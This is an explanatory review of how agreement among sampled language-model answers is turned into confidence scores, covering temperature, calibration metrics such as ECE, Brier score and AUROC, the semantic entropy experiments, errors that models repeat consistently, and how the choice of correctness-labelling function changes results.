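# Calibration of language model confidence in question answering when few answers are sampled

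## How repeated answers are turned into a confidence score

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. An answer given in ten runs out of ten is, on average, more likely to be right than one given in four out of ten. Engineers and researchers therefore use the agreement as a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should match the chance that the answer is right. This score is usually called self-consistency in the literature. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists uses that already depend on it, such as choosing between a cheap and an expensive model for a query, deciding how many more answers to sample, and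 declining to answer when the score is low.

The model's token probabilities don't directly measure its confidence in an answer, because they give the probability of one exact text and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each text has its own probability, and none of the three is the probability that the model answers Paris in any wording. Many companies that sell access to models also withhold token probabilities, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, whereas sampling needs only the text.

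Each extra answer takes another run of the model, which costs money, so people want to get by with ten answers, or five, or two. With so few, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy can come from the model itself, from the small sample, or from mistakes in marking the answers right or wrong. Most of the difficulty in this subject is telling these causes apart.

### From ten answers to one number

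Take an invented test question: in which city did the Australian parliament sit before it moved to Canberra? The right answer is Melbourne.

The procedure starts with a fixed prompt, a temperature and the number of answers to sample per question (n), which is 10 here. The model answers the question ten times, starting afresh each time because the statistics below assume that no answer depends on an earlier one.

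Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the answer can only begin with "Melbourne", which has a raw score of 2, or "Sydney", which has a raw score of 1. At temperature 1, Melbourne has a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 it rises to 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.62. Lowering the temperature makes the answers agree more although the model has learned nothing new. Close to zero, all ten answers would be the same for nearly every question and the score would be useless. An agreement score therefore means little without its temperature, and practice varies: Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering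 via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, note that earlier work used both 0.5 and 1. Temperature 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

Next comes grouping by meaning. A meaning class is a group of sampled answers that say the same thing in different words. Suppose the ten runs gave this:

| Meaning class | Sampled answers | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (4 times), "It was Melbourne" (twice), "Parliament sat in Melbourne, Victoria" (once) | 7 | 0.7 |
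| Sydney | "Sydney" (once), "Sydney, New South Wales" (once) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Adelaide | "Adelaide" (once) | 1 | 0.1 |

Comparing raw strings would find at most four matching answers out of ten and give a score of 0.4. For full-sentence answers, Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model, which first reduces each answer to a short form and then checks whether two short forms mean the same, so that "Seattle, WA" is grouped with "Seattle". For mathematics, they extract the final result, tidy its notation and compare. Lamb and colleagues use a smaller model to check whether one answer implies another, and group two answers together if each implies the other. Any of these methods can make mistakes, and with ten answers, putting one in the wrong group changes the score by 0.1.

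The last step is to count. The most frequent answer is Melbourne, and the agreement score is its share of the sample:

$$\hat c = \max_k \frac{n_k}{n} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in class $k$. (Semantic entropy, another common score, uses the shares of all the classes instead of only the largest.)

Some papers use similar scores. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts a main answer together with the samples that match it. If the main answer were Melbourne and seven of ten additional samples matched it, its score would be 8/11, or 0.73. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) scores each sampled answer by the share of the *other* samples that agree with it, which is 6/9 for a Melbourne answer and 1/9 for a Sydney answer. With fifty samples, these definitions give nearly the same score. With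 two samples that disagree, the agreement score is 0.5, while the version that leaves out the answer itself gives 0.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Checking whether a confidence of 0.7 is accurate requires many questions, because the answer to any one question is either right or wrong. For each question, a person or a program compares the model's most frequent answer with a reference answer and records a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. These labels contain some errors, but we assume for now that they are correct.

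Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, a perfectly calibrated score satisfies

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

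The usual summary in one number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ questions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is a made-up test with 200 questions and three bins:

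| Bin | Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Middle | 60 | 0.70 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.125. The Melbourne question would fall in the middle bin, where a score of 0.70 goes with an accuracy of 0.60. Because all three bins are overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus overall accuracy, or 0.765 minus 0.64. If some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, ECE would be larger than that difference.

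ECE has some well-known weaknesses. Errors inside a bin can cancel. For example, if half of a bin has confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half has confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so its gap is zero. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) objects that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. When a model is overconfident by 0.05, there are 50 errors per hundred answers instead of the expected 45 at a confidence of 0.55, but twice the expected number at 0.95, 10 instead of 5.

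ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Wang and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Lamb and colleagues prefer bins with equal numbers of questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues replace the bins with a smoothed curve. Small differences in ECE between papers may be due entirely to these choices.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and label $y_i$:

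$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Melbourne question has a confidence of 0.7 and a right answer, so it adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the sum. A wrong answer with the same confidence would have added $0.7^2 = 0.49$. If each of the 200 questions has the mean confidence of its bin, the Brier score is 0.210.

Lamb and colleagues give the standard way to split the Brier score into parts: miscalibration plus the variance of the labels, minus resolution. Miscalibration, 0.016 here, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The variance of the labels, 0.230, depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution, 0.036, measures how far the accuracies of the bins spread around the overall accuracy. A Brier score can therefore improve because confidence matches accuracy more closely, because it separates easy questions from hard ones better,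 or because the model gets more questions right.

### Good ranking, bad numbers

For some purposes, such as sending the least certain tenth of answers to a human expert, only the order of the scores matters. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as one half. (With an uncertainty score, where higher means less sure, the incorrect answer should have the higher score.) An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

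Of the answers to the 200 questions above, 128 are correct and 72 are incorrect, which makes 9,216 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 5,168 pairs, and the scores are tied in 2,800. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (5,168 + 1,400) / 9,216, or 0.71.

Now replace the three confidence values 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95 with the accuracies 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. Calibration becomes perfect, and AUROC stays exactly where it was, because every pair keeps its order. This holds for any strictly increasing change of the scores, and Martin-Maroto and colleagues conclude that AUROC carries no information about calibration. They also give the opposite case, a flat score equal to overall accuracy, which has an ECE of zero and cannot tell any answer from any other. On the made-up test the three versions compare as follows:

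| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores (0.40, 0.70, 0.95) | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.71 |
| Same order, corrected values (0.30, 0.60, 0.80) | 0 | 0.194 | 0.71 |
| 0.64 for every question | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |

By ECE, the flat score beats the agreement scores. By the other two measures it is the worst of the three.

A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gets five questions right with ten matching answers out of ten, and five questions wrong with nine out of ten. Every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, so AUROC is 1. Yet average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0.45. A user who knew to reject answers scored 0.9 would avoid every error, but would be misled by reading that score as a 90% chance of being right, because none of those answers are correct.

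*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC but does not evaluate calibration, partly because agreement scores come in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples. AUROC is a reasonable choice for comparing how well methods rank answers, but a high AUROC does not mean the scores can be read as probabilities.

Sampling fewer answers merges confidence scores that used to differ and randomly changes how some questions rank by confidence. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that a transformation that creates ties can alter AUROC, so a small sample can hurt the ranking as well as the calibration.

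### Agreement is a fact about the model

Wang and colleagues define three quantities that are easy to confuse. For a fixed prompt and temperature, the model has a true probability of giving an answer in each meaning class, and $c^*$ is the largest of these probabilities. Observing $c^*$ directly would take infinitely many answers, so the agreement score $\hat c$ estimates it from $n$ answers. The correctness label $y$ depends on the facts, or at least on the reference answer.

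Sampling more answers brings $\hat c$ closer to $c^*$, but it doesn't change how far $c^*$ is from the probability that the answer is correct. If the model strongly but wrongly associated early Australian government with Sydney, it might answer Sydney every time, whether it was sampled ten times or a thousand. The agreement score would then be 1, which would be a close estimate of $c^*$ even though the answer was wrong.

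A model's sampled answers often agree on a wrong answer. Ding analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, released in April 2025. The participants drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the most frequent answer was wrong. Mean agreement was 0.89 and accuracy was 0.48, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 equals the difference between them.

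On the same questions, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had lower agreement (0.82) but slightly higher accuracy (0.52). Its ECE was 0.30.

These numbers are less reliable because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, using 20 answers each, and again found agreement of 0.89 and accuracy of 0.48 for the larger model. Another limitation is that multiple choice makes agreement easy to reach. With four options and ten answers, some option must get at least three votes even if the model is guessing, and a model that tends to pick the same letter will look confident on every question. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from their position.

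But the problem also appears when the model has no options to choose from. Wang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, sampling 50 answers per question. Mean agreement was 0.835 and accuracy was 0.482. With 50 answers, the standard error of an observed share is at most 0.07, so the small sample can explain very little of the 0.35 gap, and nearly all of it must come from the model or the labels.

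Agreement still gives some indication of accuracy. The two were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model, prompt style and test that Ding examined, though the rank correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59.

### What five or ten answers can show

Go back to Melbourne and suppose that its true share is 0.7, meaning that the model would give this answer in 70% of an endless series of runs. Each sampled answer is then like a toss of a weighted coin. If the true share is $p$, the observed share in n answers has a standard error of

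$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gives a particular answer with probability $p = 0.7$, the standard error of that answer's share of the samples is about 0.20 with five answers, 0.14 with ten and 0.06 with fifty. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84.

An error of 0.20 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model has a 70% chance of answering Melbourne each time, there is a 17% chance that all five answers say Melbourne and a 16% chance that at most two do. The same model's confidence score on the same question can easily be 1.0 in one run and 0.6 in another. Even with ten answers, the observed share of Melbourne is exactly 0.7 only 27% of the time.

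Unanimous samples invite the most overreading. If the true share of an answer is $p$, the chance of seeing it n times out of n is $p^n$. Setting $p^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the lowest true share that is still compatible with a unanimous sample at one-sided 95% confidence:

| Sample budget (n) | Standard error if the true share is 0.7 | Lowest true share compatible with n out of n | Possible agreement scores |
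|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.22 | at most 2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | at most 5 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.74 | at most 10 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.94 | at most 50 |

A model that gives the same answer five times out of five could still give a different answer 45% of the time. Two matching answers out of two show almost nothing about a single question. Both statements assume the answer was chosen before sampling. The agreement score is instead calculated for whichever answer was most common in the sample, which raises the score on average.

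With n answers, the score can only be a multiple of 1/n. Five answers can give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a user who wants to act only on scores above 0.9 can do so only when all five agree. With ten answers and ten bins of equal width, the scores fall on the edges of the bins, and the calibration result can depend on whether each bin includes its lower or upper edge. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* avoids this by centring its bins on the possible scores.

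Sampling noise can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. For example, a model might take a long test of two-option questions and give its preferred option with probability 0.7 on each one. If that option is right on 70% of the questions, the ECE computed from the true probabilities is zero.

With five sampled answers per question, about 17% of questions get unanimous answers and a confidence of 1.0, but only about 69% of those answers are correct. Another 39% of questions get a confidence of 0.8, with an accuracy of 67%. The expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole test is 0.11. It would be 0.21 with two answers per question, 0.07 with ten and 0.05 with fifty. Adding more questions to the test would not remove this error, because each score would still be based on only five answers.

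## Ten answers per question: the semantic entropy experiments

Researchers in this field usually sample ten answers per question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) calls this number "typical" and lists the papers that use it, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as typical. The practice goes back to two papers from one research group at Oxford. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) then tested it on more models and more kinds of question.

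### The entropy of meanings

The agreement score looks only at the largest meaning class. Ten answers that split five and five get a score of 0.5. So do ten answers of which five agree and the other five are all different, although the model seems less sure in that case. Semantic entropy takes every class into account:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers question $x$ with some wording of meaning $c$. The value of $-\ln P(c \mid x)$ is zero when a meaning is certain and grows as the meaning becomes less likely. The entropy is the average of this value over the model's answers. A model that always gives the same meaning has entropy 0, and one that picks evenly among $k$ meanings has entropy $\ln k$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

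Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these answers is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers mean the same thing, so they merge into one class with probability 0.9 and semantic entropy falls to 0.33. Entropy over exact wordings would be 0.94 in both cases.

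As with the agreement score, the simplest way to estimate $P(c \mid x)$ is to count. Suppose ten answers fall into classes of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1:

| Answers in the class | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The last column adds up to 1.36 nats. The Melbourne sample, with classes of 7, 2 and 1, has an entropy of 0.80, and ten answers that all differ in meaning have the maximum entropy of 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy. It is a plug-in estimate, which treats the observed shares as the true probabilities. With ten answers, the estimate is too low on average because some meanings don't appear in the sample.

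The other version also uses the token probabilities. An answer's sequence probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks quickly with length, so Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They admit that this correction has little theoretical justification. They add up these values within each class and divide by the total over all classes. Suppose the five matching answers in the sample above have a value of 0.6 each, the next two 0.4 each and the three single answers 0.2 each. The class totals are then 3.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing by 4.4 gives shares of 0.68, 0.18 and 0.05 for each of the three single answers, and the entropy is 0.99 nats instead of 1.36.

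The 2023 paper used a different formula, the plain average of $-\ln P$ over the classes found. As printed, this formula is biased, although the paper described it as unbiased. For a model whose answers have two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 nats once both have appeared in the sample, while the true entropy is 0.33. The 2024 paper fixed this by weighting each class by its probability.

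In practice, the choice between counting and weighting matters little. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detect errors about equally well, and McCabe and colleagues found that the values of the two versions track each other closely on average.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Both papers put two answers in the same meaning class if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The entailment check includes the question, since "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" but not on its own.

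The first sampled answer starts a class. The algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of every existing class and adds it to a class if the two answers entail each other. An answer that matches no existing class starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 pairwise comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues made these comparisons with DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For full-sentence answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose decisions agreed well with human raters'.

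Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples by hand from each of their two datasets and found that the grouping was right for 92.7% in one and about 95% in the other. At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy dropped to 61% because many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the prompt.

Merging answers with different meanings makes the model look too certain, and splitting paraphrases makes it look too uncertain, as Raveendran and colleagues explain. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of splitting. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate classes and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. If ten answers split evenly between these two forms, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same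 as if they split evenly between Melbourne and Sydney.

The classes can also depend on the order of the answers. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but an imperfect classifier may match A with B and B with C while rejecting A with C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this order dependence but saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs.

### The 2023 experiment and the choice of ten

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, which supplies a paragraph containing the answer, and TriviaQA, whose trivia questions the models had to answer from memory. An answer counted as right if its Rouge-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, was above 0.3. The researchers checked 200 answers per dataset by hand and found that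 these labels were right for 89% of the CoQA answers and 96% of the TriviaQA answers.

With the largest model and ten sampled answers per question, the results were:

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mean number of meaning classes when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Mean number of meaning classes when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
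| AUROC of length-normalised entropy, without grouping | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of meaning classes | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Grouping answers by meaning gave a modest gain, about 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on CoQA. The gap between semantic entropy and p(True) was larger. p(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether a proposed answer is true.

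Kuhn and colleagues chose ten after testing up to 20 answers per question on CoQA with the three smaller models. They saw no significant improvement beyond ten and used ten for TriviaQA as well. This is weak evidence for a general rule. CoQA questions come with a text that contains the answer, and even when the models answered wrongly, their ten samples averaged fewer than two distinct meanings, so extra samples could add little. The test also measured only how well the scores ranked right and wrong answers.

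AUROC also varied with temperature and was highest at 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones too many bad answers. The 2024 paper nevertheless sampled at temperature 1, and reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. At each step, it sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and among those only from the smallest set with a combined probability of 0.9. Excluding unlikely tokens makes answers agree more often than they would under the plain temperature-1 sampling described earlier.

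### The eleventh answer

Both papers grade an eleventh answer, generated separately from the ten. Kuhn and colleagues generated it with beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once and favours likely continuations. Farquhar and colleagues sampled it at a temperature of 0.1 as an estimate of the model's "best generation". Both papers use the entropy of the ten answers to predict whether the eleventh is right, so a user who copies the method must generate eleven answers.

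The eleventh answer usually matches the most frequent of the ten, but it can differ. Suppose a model answers Melbourne 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time. It always words the second answer as "Sydney", while its Melbourne answers begin with "Melbourne" (25%), "It" (25%) or "Parliament" (20%), so "Sydney" is the most likely opening. A temperature of 0.1 magnifies the differences between openings, and the eleventh answer would be Sydney about 75% of the time. The correctness label would then usually be for Sydney, even though about seven of the ten samples would be Melbourne.

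For this reason, the AUROC figures from these papers don't carry over directly to the agreement score, which is the confidence in the most frequent answer. Semantic entropy describes the question rather than any particular answer, so it is the same whichever sampled answer is graded.

### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar and colleagues moved to post-trained models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They asked for each answer as one full sentence and used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school mathematics (SVAMP). They left out the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. A short reference answer shares few words with a full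 sentence, so they used GPT-4 to judge whether the two meant the same thing. The sample budget was again ten answers per question, which they chose after separately analysing the number of generations.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC values were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| p(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
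| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy now outperformed entropy without grouping by about 0.10, far more than in 2023. Longer answers probably explain much of this, since a full sentence can vary in many more ways than a name. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. However, p(True) seemed to improve with size, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it might become more competitive for very capable models. All six models are several generations old, so the ranking of methods in this table is a poor guide to what would work best today.

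A second experiment used far fewer answers per question. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, from which the researchers extracted 150 factual claims and found 45 of them wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 made up six questions that the claim would answer and gave three new answers to each. The researchers computed the counting version of semantic entropy over the three answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. Four answers allow only five entropy values, but averaging over six questions gives a much finer scale. The scores ranked the claims better than p(True) and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Each claim took eighteen new answers in total, so the result doesn't show that three are enough.

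### Later comparisons

Other groups have found smaller advantages for semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeats the set-up of ten answers plus one low-temperature answer with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three of the same datasets. When a model judged correctness, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. It was also less sensitive than its competitors to the choice of correctness function. But crude measures such as the answers' mean length, or how much their length varied, did about as well or better.

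*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods using five sampled answers at temperature 1. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. Perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer, had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.76. Semantic entropy's poor result may be partly due to sampling five answers instead of ten. The inclusion of multiple-choice questions probably matters too, because their answers have hardly any alternative wordings, so grouping them by meaning adds little.

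Again using ten answers per question, McCabe and colleagues ranked methods by AUROC across five models and four datasets. Both versions of semantic entropy ranked below estimates of how many different meanings the model could produce, including ones not yet sampled. They also ranked below kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of all-or-nothing classes.

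Another complaint is the amount of computation the method requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that it needs ten generations per question, followed by comparisons whose number grows with the square of the sample size.

### A ranking and not a probability

The AUROC figures above measure how well entropy ranks answers, but they don't give the chance that an answer with an entropy of, say, 0.7 is right. Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accuracy improves when a system refuses the most uncertain questions, but that measure also uses only the order of the scores.

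Kuhn and colleagues avoided the Brier score because, they argued, computing it requires the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer, which cannot be calculated for free text. The share of sampled answers with that meaning is an estimate of this total, and both Nakkiran and colleagues and Wang and colleagues later used such shares to test calibration on open-ended questions.

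Entropy can't be read as the probability that an answer is right, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats and each answer has a 50% chance of being right. If it gives three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is almost the same, 0.64 nats, but the leading answer has an 80% chance of being right. Turning entropies into probabilities requires fitting a conversion on questions with known answers, and neither paper did this.

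The finding that ten answers are enough therefore applies to ranking. In the perfectly calibrated two-option example from the previous section, sampling noise alone produced an ECE of 0.07 with ten answers.

### Errors the model repeats

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes that the method works because a model consistently gives the correct answer when it is certain and produces arbitrary answers when it is not. Farquhar and colleagues call the arbitrary wrong answers confabulations. In their example, a model was asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, when only the random seed changed. Repeated sampling exposes such errors because the model's answers vary from sample to sample.

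Like the agreement score, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training data, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. Farquhar acknowledged this in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" argues that confabulations make up a large part of all errors. Its evidence is that semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on internal activations, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This evidence is weak, since a simple classifier trained on 400 questions may just be a poor detector.

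Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They drew 15 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's wrong main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the other errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors show no disagreement, while some correct answers show a little and so look more doubtful. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations and tested on the same dataset did much better on the self-consistent errors, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86.

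*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answers were wrong on nearly half of the questions where they all matched. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples. Tan and colleagues compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. Asking a different model may help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer every time.

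## How correctness labels change the results

AUROC and ECE both compare a score with labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used a program or a model to label answers. Only 23% of those papers checked the automatic labels against human ones.

The choice of correctness labels can change which uncertainty method looks best. In the workshop paper *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, Santilli et al. (2024) found that two earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions because one marked answers by word overlap and the other with a judging model. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) ran a larger follow-up experiment that changed only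 the labels.

### From a comparison to a label

A correctness function takes a model's answer and a reference answer and decides whether the first is right. The oldest functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

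$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Melbourne" and the model answers "Parliament sat in Melbourne before it moved to Canberra". One word out of nine matches, so precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.2. The answer counts as right with an F1 threshold of 0.1, but wrong with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5.

If the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, F1 is 2/(L+1) for an answer of L words. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects every answer longer than three words, and a threshold of 0.3 rejects every answer longer than five. The 2023 semantic entropy paper used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and its labels were mostly right because the answers were short, but the same rule fails on full sentences.

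ROUGE-L recall avoids this problem because it ignores the length of the model's answer. The sentence about Melbourne gets a recall of 1, but so does "Sydney or Melbourne". Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could therefore score well by listing several answers.

Embedding methods compare meanings instead of words. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. SentenceBERT compares one embedding per text, while BERTScore compares the texts token by token. Both return a similarity score, so they also need a threshold.

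The third approach uses a judging model. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether one text agrees factually with another. It returns a score, and the usual threshold is 0.5. A prompted judge is a general language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer and outputs yes or no, so it needs no threshold.

### Agreement with people

To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, 150 each for TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The prompt asked the model for one brief but complete sentence.

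They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 92% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.84. A function that marks every answer wrong has a kappa of 0, even if most of the answers are wrong.

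| Correctness function | Threshold | Kappa with the four people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5 72B) | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | none | 0.83–0.86 |

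The two judging models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5, a common choice in earlier papers, was useless for judging whether these answers were correct.

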